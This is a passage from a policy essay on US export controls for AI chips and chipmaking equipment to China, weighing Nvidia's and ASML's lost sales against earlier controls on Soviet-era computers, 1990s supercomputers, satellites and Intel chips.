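A fairer test might use the sales Nvidia could make in China if both governments allowed them. In November 2025 Huang put these at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls. That was 22% of Nvidia's annualised revenue at the time, and 11% of its annualised revenue in October 2026. The Chinese market has probably grown since, so his figure may now be too low. But Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year without those sales, and I can't find a research project that the company says it dropped for lack of revenue from China.

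### When other customers are waiting

Losing a customer costs a company little if another will buy the same product. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer B300 on closely related processes, and both chips use the same generation of high-bandwidth memory, so Nvidia can choose which to order. The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* describes the US government's 25% fee as a tariff on H200s that pass through the United States on their way to China. This comparison uses the prices given earlier and assumes that Nvidia bears the tariff.

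| | H200 sold in China | B300 sold elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $27,000 | $40,000 |
| Left after the 25% tariff | $20,250 | $40,000 |
| Large processor dies in each chip | 1 | 2 |
| Revenue per die | $20,250 | $20,000 |
| Revenue per gigabyte of memory | $144 | $139 |

At these rough prices, Nvidia earns about the same from its scarce dies and memory wherever it sells them. Without the tariff, selling to China would bring in about 35% more per die, so the controls would cost Nvidia a moderate amount.

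Nvidia can't reuse the silicon and memory in chips it has already made, such as the H200s stored in Hong Kong, and may have to sell those chips elsewhere at a discount. Sudden controls cost companies more than ones they can see coming. When Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and parts it had ordered for China.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2026 that the new limits on overseas rentals wouldn't reduce total revenue, because so many customers were waiting for chips such as Vera Rubin. The Vanguard USA also reports a forecast from the investment bank Jefferies that the rules might cut data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, which is 10% to 14% of such revenue at the October rate. Kress had a reason to reassure investors, but Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter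 supports her. The company expected revenue of $130 billion with no data-centre computing sales to China. That is about 12% more than in the quarter before, but the quarter is a week longer than usual, so average weekly revenue would rise by about 4%.

Kress had sounded different in August 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted her as saying, "Every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy." The two statements are compatible because Nvidia at the time had H20s that it had built for China and couldn't easily sell to anyone else, so a Chinese order was extra revenue.

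The shortage won't necessarily last. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the latest part of that rise, from $279 billion to $390 billion, mainly to long-term memory contracts. About $203 billion of the total falls due in the financial year ending in January 2028. If American companies cut their AI spending before then, Nvidia would have parts to use up and fewer customers, and losing China would cost it far more than it does now.

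### Companies that make chipmaking machines

China matters more to companies that make chipmaking machines than to Nvidia. ASML's finance chief expects China to provide about 20% of the company's revenue from new and used machines in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). In the third quarter the share was 23%, or about €1.9 billion. At ASML's average gross margin, those sales brought in €1.1 billion of gross profit, equal to 21% of its operating income, compared with 11% for Nvidia by the same calculation. Some American toolmakers have depended on China even more. It provided about 37% of Applied Materials' revenue and 42% of Lam Research's in their 2024 financial years, when Chinese factories were stockpiling machines.

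ASML also has other customers waiting. ASML (2026) expects its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 to fall short of demand, and some customers already want to place orders for 2030. A South Korean memory maker could take an immersion DUV machine meant for China, but some other machines would be harder to redirect. Chinese factories buy many tools for mainstream chips, while much of the growth in other countries is in EUV machines, which China can't buy. ASML expects its EUV revenue to grow by more than 45% in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

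Toolmakers also earn money from machines after selling them. Servicing and upgrades provided 28% of ASML's third-quarter revenue. The MATCH Act would originally have stopped companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but Eastland reported for Bloomberg in December 2026 that lawmakers had softened the bill to require permission instead. This change would protect some of the toolmakers' income and also help Chinese factories keep their machines running.

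ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors in October that the likelihood of a major Chinese competitor was "still pretty low", though losing access to ASML's tools would give Chinese companies more motivation to compete. If he is right, ASML could lose its Chinese sales without losing its technical lead. But he has an interest in reassuring investors that ASML has no serious rivals.

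Selling machines can also help a future competitor. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes a hypothetical from a CSIS report in which the United States sells China nuclear submarines. American shipbuilders would earn large profits for a while, and Chinese engineers would take the submarines apart to learn how to build their own. The comparison fits lithography machines better than AI chips. A factory can use one of these machines to make chips for years while engineers study it, and the team in Shenzhen built its EUV prototype partly from old ASML components.

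### What happened to companies that lost Chinese customers

The best evidence on sellers' losses comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which takes no money from chip companies. The paper studies American suppliers to Chinese companies that Washington had placed on the Entity List or two similar lists. It compares them with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

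The affected suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than expected in the 20 days after an announcement, a loss of $857 million for the average company and about $130 billion for all 156. Over the next three years, they had 8.6% less revenue and 6.6% fewer employees than they would otherwise have had. They also dropped Chinese customers that weren't on any list, perhaps for fear that those customers would resell the goods. They found no new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

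This seems to count against the idea that sellers can simply find other buyers. But the accounts end in 2022, before the AI boom, and most of the suppliers didn't have buyers waiting as Nvidia does. The paper doesn't measure research spending, but it finds no significant fall in capital spending, which suggests that the companies still expected to have good uses for new equipment.

The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, which reflects investors' expectations as well as the companies' actual losses. A follow-up study, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds reacted to the controls by selling shares in companies that export to China. Some of the fall may therefore have come from investors avoiding these exporters as a group.

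Foreign companies that supplied the listed Chinese firms earned more after the controls, especially those in countries allied with the United States. Crosignani and colleagues cite the example of ASML, whose machines Chinese companies kept buying for years before the Dutch government restricted their sale. When only the United States imposes a control, an American company can lose a sale with little effect on China.

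CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* compared research spending at the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks in the two years before and after each set of controls. It grouped the companies by whether their executives had told investors that the controls affected them.

| | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after Huawei's listing in 2019 | about +30% | about +30% |
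| Patent filings after Huawei's listing in 2019 | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

The controls didn't stop these companies from spending more on research. But ChatGPT appeared a few weeks after the October 2022 controls, and the companies Washington had restricted were the ones selling what AI developers suddenly wanted. CSIS itself offers the AI boom as an explanation. If the boom added 50 percentage points to their research growth and the controls took away 10, they would still have come out 40 points ahead. The study also chose its companies from the index as it stood in September 2024, so any that had shrunk enough to drop out are missing.

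An earlier CSIS paper, *Balancing the Ledger*, was more pessimistic, concluding that lost market share could undermine American companies over time and that some toolmakers were already losing significant revenue. CSIS takes money from the industry too. CSIS's *Corporations* lists Qualcomm among donors of at least $250,000 and ASML among those giving $100,000 to $249,999. Both would probably gain from looser controls, so CSIS's finding of no harm to innovation goes against their interests.

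The largest estimates of harm come from ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025), which models a complete end to American chip sales to China. American companies would lose $77 billion in sales in the first year. They spend 17.7% of their revenue on research, so ITIF applies that share to the lost sales and concludes that research spending would fall by about $14 billion, from $56 billion. The industry would support over 80,000 fewer jobs. After five years the American share of the world market would be 38% instead of 48%.

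Washington has never proposed anything so broad. ITIF's mildest case is closer to the actual controls. In it, companies lose a tenth of their Chinese sales and cut research spending by $1.4 billion. This case also assumes that research spending rises and falls in step with revenue. At Nvidia, the company the chip controls affect most, operating expenses rose by 57% in the year to October 2026 while revenue rose by 103%. The assumption may suit smaller companies with thin profits better.

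In ITIF's model, mainland Chinese companies also pick up only $9 billion of the $77 billion, while South Korean companies pick up $21 billion. These figures depend on a shaky estimate of what American companies sell in China. In the model, American companies lose $20 billion of memory sales there, although Micron, the main American memory maker, sold only about $25 billion worldwide in its 2024 financial year.

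Predictions for single companies can be misleading as well. ITIF's earlier essay cited an estimate that Qualcomm would lose $11.8 billion of sales in 2024 because Huawei had begun making its own phone chips. Qualcomm's revenue rose by about 9% in its 2024 financial year, though it might have risen more with Huawei as a customer.

### Competing for customers in other countries

Nvidia's argument about influence doesn't depend on whether the company needs the money. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia prepares for exponential growth in AI inference* quotes Nvidia as saying in November 2025 that America must be "the platform of choice for every commercial business, including those in China". Huang told Patel that otherwise Chinese developers would tune their open models to Huawei's chips, the models would spread to the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and customers there would choose the chips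 that ran them best.

The first part of this forecast is plausible. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and DeepSeek has adapted one for Huawei's chips. But a developer that wants users abroad also has to support the chips those users own, which are mostly Nvidia's. If the developer doesn't, someone else can adapt the model to them. CUDA's large base of existing software helps Nvidia even if the company can't get chips past Chinese customs.

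Huawei also has few chips to export. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware. Her office withdrew the statement a day later. Earlier that month, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American rules. Huawei has since said it has no plans for a full expansion abroad.

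Even if Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, it would send abroad the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s, compared with Nvidia's total production of 23 million that year. On Epoch AI's most optimistic forecast, a quarter of Huawei's 2030 output would equal about 4.5 million H100s, enough to equip many countries that don't need the largest data centres. Huang's worry is therefore more reasonable for the next decade than for this one.

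Selling chips to China could make that competition start sooner. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100,000 H200s and cancel orders for 200,000 Ascends. If no other Chinese customer wants those Ascends, Huawei can offer them in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, and Nvidia would have 100,000 fewer chips to sell there. As long as both companies are short of chips, keeping Nvidia's chips out of China leaves more of them for other countries and keeps Huawei's in China.

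Huang uses the comparison with telecommunications to warn about what happens once that shortage ends. The United States had leading makers of telephone network equipment in the 1990s and now has no large supplier of mobile networks, while Huawei sells them across much of the world. But Washington didn't cause that loss by keeping American companies out of China. Lucent and Motorola both sold network equipment there. Lucent's worldwide revenue fell from about $38 billion in 1999 to under $9 billion in 2003, after telephone companies everywhere cut their spending. It merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens in 2011.

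American policy did play some part. European governments agreed on a single standard for mobile phones, GSM, which most of the world adopted, while American carriers divided between GSM and rival systems. Huawei also had help that its competitors lacked from the state-owned China Development Bank, which offered Huawei's foreign customers billions of dollars in credit, so a telephone company in a poor country could buy a network without paying for it at once. Access to the Chinese market wouldn't have protected Lucent from that, and it wouldn't protect Nvidia if Beijing financed AI data centres abroad in the same way. Nvidia would have to match the financing there, perhaps with loans from Washington.

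Once a country has bought a network, changing supplier is expensive. Congress has provided nearly $5 billion to remove Huawei's and ZTE's equipment from American networks, most of them small and rural. AI chips are probably easier to replace, since data centres buy new ones every few years and an Nvidia server doesn't have to work with the Huawei server it replaces. Huawei also had less trouble getting chips for its base stations than it has getting AI processors. It could buy base station chips from American companies until 2019 and from TSMC until 2020, but it has to get most of its AI processors from SMIC.

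## Earlier controls that met the same objection

Long before concerns about Huawei, American companies complained that export controls handed business to foreign rivals. Congress responded in 1977 by adding a test for futility to the law. The test is whether a controlled item has "foreign availability", meaning that the target country can already get something as good, in sufficient quantity, without buying it from the United States.

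### What the law asks

In the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, Congress told the president not to restrict goods that foreign suppliers already offered in significant quantities and comparable quality, unless lifting the restriction would harm national security or foreign policy. Officials needed reliable evidence of the foreign supply, and a licence applicant's uncorroborated word wasn't enough.

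The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 kept a weaker version of the earlier rule on foreign availability. Its statement of policy says the United States should use unilateral controls on widely available goods only to protect specific security and foreign policy interests. Another section requires the Commerce Department to have a process for assessing foreign availability and a mechanism for addressing it, but doesn't require the department to lift the control.

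The detailed rules, in Part 768 of the export regulations, are out of date. They still cite the 1979 act, most of which Congress repealed in 2018 (U.S. Code), and still group Estonia and Romania, now both NATO members, with Russia and North Korea. This table summarises the four requirements in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*.

| Requirement | Meaning | Examples of evidence |
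|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from another country | Sales receipts, shipping documents, local production |
| Non-US source | The supplier is outside American jurisdiction | Makers' names, origins of the components |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the US control ineffective; for China, enough to meet its military needs | Mass production, foreign stocks, spare factory capacity |
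| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics that the control specifies, and is similar in function, technical approach, performance, maintenance and service life | Samples, users' statements, independent comparisons |

If an item meets all four, the department has to remove the licence requirement unless the president decides that removing it would harm national security. The president then has six months, or 18 with an extension, to persuade the supplying country's government to end the supply. If the negotiations fail, the department has to lift the control anyway. This procedure assumes that the supplier is in a third country whose government might cooperate. If the supplier were Huawei, Washington would have to persuade Beijing to stop a Chinese company from selling to Chinese customers.

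The test is about present supply, so a company can't meet it by arguing that China will get the technology eventually, even if it shows that Chinese factories will probably make enough chips in 2030. The 1979 act did provide for forecasts, but if goods seemed likely to become available abroad, the president was supposed to start negotiations to prevent it rather than lift the control early.

Nvidia couldn't easily use Part 768 today, because it covers only controls that the government imposes for national security. The Commerce Department's AI chip rules officially rest on "regional stability" instead. But the four requirements are still a useful way to check the futility claim, and the results are mixed:

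- Huawei's chips are clearly available in China, but SMIC makes them with American equipment, so Washington could deny that they come from a non-US source.
- Huawei can't meet commercial demand, but the quantity that matters is what China's military needs. The armed forces might need only a small part of 1.5 million chips a year. Huang could fairly use this point, unless American officials count commercial AI as part of China's military potential.
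- The Ascend 950's processing score is above the 4,800 at which a chip needs a licence, but the chip is still a poor match for Nvidia's best.

### How rarely the test has freed anything

The government has seldom lifted a control because the goods were available abroad. GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's audit agency, counted 35 assessments of foreign availability that the Commerce Department had begun by July 1987, of which it had finished nine. Two led to decontrol, four found no foreign availability, and in the other three the department decided that the goods had never needed a licence. The finished cases took 16 months on average, although the department's standard was 90 days.

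Part of the delay came from the Defense Department, which often disputed findings that a control was futile but had never disputed a finding that one wasn't futile. Commerce was reluctant to overrule the department. Company officials told GAO that industry wouldn't use the programme unless it produced results, so the small number of cases doesn't prove that few controls were futile.

The next such assessment after the early 1990s began in September 2014, according to Electronic Design's *SEMI wins semiconductor etch equipment export control ruling* (2015). SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, argued that China could already make plasma etching machines, which cut fine patterns into silicon wafers. American officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a Chinese chip factory that used such a machine, and found that the machines met all four requirements, according to a notice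 in the Federal Register (2015). The Chinese toolmaker AMEC had helped SEMI make its case. The finding made it easier for AMEC's American competitors to sell in China, but it also gave AMEC official American recognition that Chinese machines were comparable to American ones.

Washington couldn't drop the control on its own, because 41 countries had agreed to it under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral export control agreement. It proposed removing the machines from the common list, and in May 2015 it added a licence exception for American exporters. The finding showed only that this control was futile for one generation of machines, and Washington has since restricted some more advanced etching machines.

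### Computers for the Soviet bloc

From 1949 the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Computers were among its main concerns. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how, to keep Britain in CoCom, Washington let it sell slower computers to the East but strictly limited its sales of faster ones.

Critics said the Soviets would get computers from someone else. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, written while CoCom still existed, pointed out that American companies no longer had a monopoly on powerful computers and called the attempt to stop their spread "increasingly futile". In 1978, for example, President Carter blocked the sale of a Sperry Univac computer to the Soviet news agency TASS to protest the trials of dissidents, and TASS bought a French one. Soviet agents also set up bogus companies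 in Western Europe to buy computers and smuggle them to Moscow, according to Time's *Playing Computer Catch-Up*.

The Soviet Union still fell further behind. Goodman's *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* records that it was one of the few countries with a working electronic computer in the early 1950s. In the 1970s Carl Hammer, a Sperry Univac executive who often visited Soviet computer centres, thought the Soviets were nearly equal to the Americans in designing computers but had failed to master chips. *Time* reported that American engineers could fit 10,000 to 50,000 components on a chip, and Soviet engineers no more than 500 to 2,000. The CIA subtitled its *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) "Little Prospect for Catching Up". Huawei now has a problem similar to the one Hammer described, because it can design better chips than the factories available to it can make.

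It is hard to tell how much of this lag the controls caused, because the Soviet system had plenty of other handicaps. Time noted that poor telephone lines and limits on the exchange of ideas kept Soviet programmers from sharing what they learned. Tech Monitor blamed slow approvals, saying that officials might decide in 1983 to copy a current personal computer and still be a year and a half from production at the start of 1986. The government had also decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers, announced in 1964, and Soviet factories began producing the copies in the early 1970s. A country that copies foreign machines will always be some years behind, even without export controls.

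Cars are a useful comparison because the West didn't restrict them in the same way as computers. Fiat helped the Soviet Union build a car factory in the late 1960s, and the factory was still making versions of a 1960s Fiat when the country collapsed. The Soviet economy could evidently fall behind even with Western help, but that doesn't mean the computer controls had no effect. Cappiello concludes in *Minding the Gap* that policies on both sides widened the computing gap far more than anyone had expected.

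The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that a control can be useful despite smuggling and copying. It is weaker evidence that controls will hold back China, which has competing private companies and a large commercial market for what its engineers build.

### Supercomputer thresholds in the 1990s

After the Cold War, the US government still wanted to keep nuclear weapons laboratories in Russia and China from getting the fastest computers. It set export thresholds in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of the total processing performance score for AI chips. American computer makers objected that ordinary machines would soon pass any threshold and that foreign customers would get them anyway.

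Goodman, who had earlier written about Soviet computing, took up this problem with Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They looked for two levels of performance:

1. The floor is the level below which control is impracticable. It depends on how many machines manufacturers have sold, how small and cheap they are, whether dealers resell them, and whether a buyer can add processors later. A government can keep track of 50 room-sized machines, but it can't keep track of 50,000 that fit under a desk.
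2. The ceiling comes from military uses. Officials identify the important tasks that need more computing power than the floor, and set the threshold no higher than the least demanding of them.

If the floor is at 5,000 MTOPS and the least demanding important task above it needs 10,000, a threshold between the two can be useful. If the floor rises to 12,000, the control can no longer protect that task, and officials have to look for a more demanding one. If no important task remains above the floor, the control is futile.

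In 1995 the study put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and projected that it would reach about 7,000 by 1997. Many American military applications needed either about 7,000 MTOPS or at least 10,000. From January 1996 the Clinton administration let companies sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian customers in China and Russia without a licence. The limit for military customers was 2,000. In 1998 GAO objected that the study had too little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and hadn't examined how countries of concern would use them.

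The floor kept rising because processors kept improving and engineers learned to connect many cheap ones. By 1999 Apple was advertising that the US government had classified its new desktop computer as a weapon. This was an exaggeration, but the machine was fast enough to fall under the export rules for some countries. The civilian threshold rose with the floor:

| Year | Threshold (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
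| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Better technology was only part of the cause, since the threshold tripled in the five months between August 2000 and January 2001, faster than processors improved. Officials were also catching up with sales that had already happened, and computer companies were lobbying hard.

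The critics were right that no fixed threshold could last, but they were less convincing about the most powerful machines, which few countries could make. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence. The sale suggests that American machines were valuable to the laboratory, although it might have had other ways to get similar ones.

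For AI chips, the floor is the compute that China can get despite the controls, and the ceiling is the least compute that a dangerous use requires. People who make the futility claim usually discuss only the floor. Huang's reply about Claude Mythos was unusual because he argued that the floor had already passed the ceiling. The floor also rose for a different reason in the 1990s, when American companies raised it themselves by selling fast processors to everyone. Nvidia's best accelerators are easier to track because they are expensive and come from a few factories.

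### Satellites as munitions

In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built satellite on board, and engineers from American satellite companies helped investigate the failure. Members of Congress feared that this had helped China improve its missiles. In 1998 they put commercial communications satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for missiles and fighter jets. The change covered satellite parts as well as whole satellites, and applied to sales to every country, including allies.

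The industry predicted that customers would buy elsewhere, and some did. The European company that became Thales Alenia Space marketed an "ITAR-free" satellite, built without American parts that required a munitions licence, so Chinese rockets could launch it. A Chinese rocket launched one, ChinaSat 6B, in 2007. The label turned out not to be entirely accurate, and Thales Alenia dropped the line in about 2013, after American authorities penalised a US company, Aeroflex, over unlicensed exports of electronic parts.

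How much business American manufacturers lost is disputed. Critics of the law often said that the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83% to 50% within about a decade. But customers worldwide ordered only about 20 large satellites in a typical year, so losing three orders would cut a country's share by 15 percentage points. The share also depends on whether it is measured in satellites or revenue. In a 2007 government survey, companies attributed about $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to the rules. That was a small part of the American space industry's revenue, though a serious loss for some suppliers of parts. The companies also had a reason to blame the rules for orders they would have lost anyway.

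Other events in the same period may also have reduced the American share of the satellite market. The satellite telephone company Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, demand for satellites fell when the telecommunications boom ended, and European manufacturers merged into larger competitors. Thales Alenia and its rival Astrium would probably have taken some American business even without the 1998 law. The ITAR-free satellite is better evidence that the law did harm than the market shares are, because its makers designed it specifically to avoid American rules.

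Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, voted for the 1998 satellite law. In 2026 he cited it in Townhall, a conservative news site, to argue against adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill. He wrote that the law "ultimately gave competitors a reason to build around it" and that Congress took nearly 15 years to change it. Administrations couldn't adjust the rules because Congress had written them into law. This is a good argument for letting officials set chip thresholds, given how often they had to raise the supercomputer thresholds.

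Tiahrt's comparison is less persuasive as an argument for selling chips to China. Congress relaxed the satellite rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list the next year, but the ban on exporting them to China stayed. Most of the commercial damage came from making allied customers go through the munitions process. Tiahrt also objects that the new bills would press allied toolmakers to adopt American restrictions. European companies could sell ITAR-free satellites because their governments hadn't adopted the American rules, which suggests that such pressure may be necessary. But the pressure could also encourage toolmakers to remove American parts from their machines, as Thales Alenia did with its satellites.

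### Intel's chips and the Sunway TaihuLight

In February 2015 the Commerce Department added China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputer centres to the Entity List because it believed their machines supported work on nuclear weapons. The government then refused Intel a licence to supply chips for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, the university's supercomputer in Guangzhou, which was the fastest in the world at the time.

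Critics warned that the refusal would push China to make its own chips. Sixteen months later China unveiled the Sunway TaihuLight, which was nearly three times as fast as Tianhe-2 on the standard ranking test and used only Chinese-designed processors. Many people concluded that the refusal had backfired.

The dates don't fit that conclusion. Engineers need several years to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it, so they must have started work on the TaihuLight well before the ban. An earlier processor from the same ShenWei family was already running a large supercomputer in Jinan in 2011. The TaihuLight also came from an organisation in Wuxi that wasn't one of the four Washington had listed.

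Tianhe-2 is a better test because it was the machine that lost its Intel chips. The university developed a Chinese accelerator to replace them and finished the upgrade around 2018, at least two years late. The upgraded machine had a peak speed of about 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second), compared with the planned 110. The ban seems to have delayed the upgrade and made the machine slightly slower, but it also gave the university a strong reason to finish its own accelerator.

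Like Huawei's chips, the TaihuLight had slow memory, and on a test that depends more on moving data it reached only about two-thirds of Tianhe-2's speed. It also needed only 40,960 processors, while DeepSeek alone plans to install about four times as many Ascends. A government can pay for one supercomputer whatever each chip costs, but supplying a whole AI industry requires making millions of chips at an affordable price.

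### Why some controls lasted longer than others

People usually choose these cases to support one side or the other, so they aren't a fair sample of export controls. The differences between them do help explain the results.

| Control | Alternative suppliers | Pace of the technology | Allied cooperation | What the controls covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-bloc computers | Few for the fastest machines | Fast | Substantial, with exceptions | Computers and the means of making them |
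| 1990s supercomputers | Few for complete machines, many for processors | Very fast | Partial | Mainly the computers |
| Satellites after 1998 | Several in Europe | Slow | Very little | Satellites and their parts |
| Intel chips in 2015 | Chinese designers, in small numbers | Fast | Little needed | Chips for four institutions |
| AI chips since 2022 | Mainly Huawei, which is short of supply | Fast | Partial, and mostly on machines | Chips and the means of making them |

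The satellite control had the most obvious weakness, because European companies could already make good satellites and were free to sell them. No company outside the United States offers China large numbers of chips comparable to Nvidia's. The Foreign Direct Product Rule also covers many foreign-made chips, which reduces the risk of a new "ITAR-free" supplier. But the rule gives foreign companies a reason to look for tools without American technology.

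The pace of a technology can make an export control more or less effective. Satellites change slowly and last for about 15 years, so a competitor that catches up can stay competitive for a long time. Computers changed so quickly that a model the Soviets copied could be obsolete before they had built many. But fast progress also makes thresholds obsolete, so the 1979 act allowed officials to raise them every year. Leaving the limit for AI chips unchanged makes the control stricter as Nvidia's best chips improve, but if officials raise it too far, they lose most of the delay the control creates. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent American rule changes could cut the performance gap between restricted and permitted chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. At the rate of progress they measured, this would shorten a lag of about 6.5 years to 2.6.

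Controls on the means of production have the further advantage of limiting what a country can build for itself. For this reason, the 1979 act required the Defense Department to give priority to manufacturing know-how and "keystone" equipment. In the 1980s assessments that GAO reviewed, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on the saws that cut finished wafers into chips, because the Soviet bloc could get them elsewhere. It kept its controls on step-and-repeat machines, which print the patterns on the wafers, because the bloc couldn't get those elsewhere. Lithography equipment is still the hardest for China to replace, but the etching case shows that controls on production equipment can also become futile once a Chinese toolmaker can build enough machines of good enough quality.

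## How the two claims have shaped American decisions since 2022

For about two decades before 2022, American officials tried to keep China's chip industry a set distance behind their own. GAO reported in 2002 that licensing officials aimed to keep China at least two generations behind, although Chinese factories that had once lagged by seven to ten years were already within two years or less. As American technology improved, China could buy better chips and machines. Under this "sliding scale," officials accepted that China would eventually get each technology and tried only to control when. The policy also let American companies keep most of their Chinese sales.

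### Sullivan's speech and the first rules

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected the sliding scale in a speech on September 16, 2022. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America "must maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips, because so many other technologies depend on them.

Sullivan rejected the futility claim, since he assumed that restrictions could enlarge the American lead. As evidence, he said the controls imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine had forced the Russian army to use chips from dishwashers. But Russia has no equivalent of Huawei or SMIC, and it kept getting Western chips through other countries. Sullivan didn't use the lost-market claim, and he didn't need to, because a valuable enough lead is worth keeping even if it means losing sales.

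The first rules followed three weeks later. They restricted powerful AI chips, the machines for making advanced processors and memory, and the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. The Commerce Department cited China's military modernisation, weapons development and surveillance as its reasons. Officials took seriously one version of the futility claim, that foreign companies would supply whatever American ones couldn't. They therefore extended the rules to many foreign-made chips, and in January 2023 they persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict exports of some of their own chipmaking machines.

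The new chip threshold, a score of 4,800 at which a chip now needs a licence, didn't rise as technology improved. Nvidia's H100, which was just reaching customers in October 2022, scores about 3.3 times that, and the newer B300 scores more than 11 times the threshold. By leaving the threshold unchanged, Washington could widen the gap between the chips Americans and Chinese could buy.

### Tightening in 2023 and 2024

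Huang was already making both the futility and the perversity arguments by May 2023, when he told the Financial Times that if the Chinese couldn't buy from the United States, "they'll just build it themselves". The Commerce Department still tightened the rules that October. The 2022 rule had covered only chips that were both fast and good at exchanging data, so it didn't cover the H800. The new rule dropped the data-exchange condition. It also covered companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they operated, and required licences for exports to about 40 more countries through which chips might reach China.

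The Semiconductor Industry Association replied that overly broad, unilateral controls hurt American companies "without advancing national security as they encourage overseas customers to look elsewhere". The Commerce Department still allowed a weaker chip, and Nvidia offered the H20. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limits, she would restrict it the next day. Nvidia then sold the H20 for more than a year.

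In December 2024 the Commerce Department restricted high-bandwidth memory and 24 more kinds of chipmaking equipment, and added 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List. The memory rule was aimed at what China found hardest to make for itself, but Chinese companies had already had time to stockpile it, partly because Washington spent months negotiating with its allies. Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after the announcement.

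Less than three weeks after issuing those rules, Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand". She thought public investment in American chipmaking mattered more than export controls. Taken literally, her "fool's errand" remark was the futility claim, made by the official in charge of the controls. But she had just tightened them, so she presumably thought a temporary delay was worth having.

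### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during Biden's last full week in office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. Most other countries could import roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over about three years, with more available for approved companies and governments. The existing restrictions on China stayed in place. One aim of the rule was to reduce smuggling and overseas rentals.

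American companies argued that the rule would make them lose markets in other countries. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, predicted in February 2025 that countries facing limits would turn to China, as many had for 5G telephone networks. Smith was saying that the rule would cause the loss, whereas under the lost-market claim the loss is certain whatever Washington does.

The Trump administration announced in May, two days before companies had to comply, that it was withdrawing the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class. Smith's argument therefore probably influenced the decision, as did commercial interests. Trump was touring the Gulf that week and announcing large AI investments with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both of which faced limits under the rule. Smith's argument was a weak forecast for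 2025, since Huawei had very few chips to export.

### Dependence becomes official policy

In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, telling the company that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials evidently thought the H20 gave China something it couldn't easily replace. The next month Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that China already had AI, and that Washington could decide only whether it ran on American platforms. He also said on that call that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition strengthened them abroad. Senator Ruben Gallego read that remark back to him 18 months later, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

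The administration reversed itself in July and adopted Huang's argument as policy. Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, said the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that without Nvidia, Huawei would have the Chinese market to itself and could use the revenue to expand abroad.

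Lutnick needed the H20 to be weak enough to do little for Chinese AI but good enough to keep Chinese developers on CUDA. Those requirements are in tension, since developers won't stay on a platform for a chip they can't do much with. A chip that runs finished models well but trains new ones badly might still keep programmers on CUDA without helping China build its best models, and the H20 was roughly such a chip. But running models is also where Huawei is most competitive, so there was little reason to expect lasting dependence.

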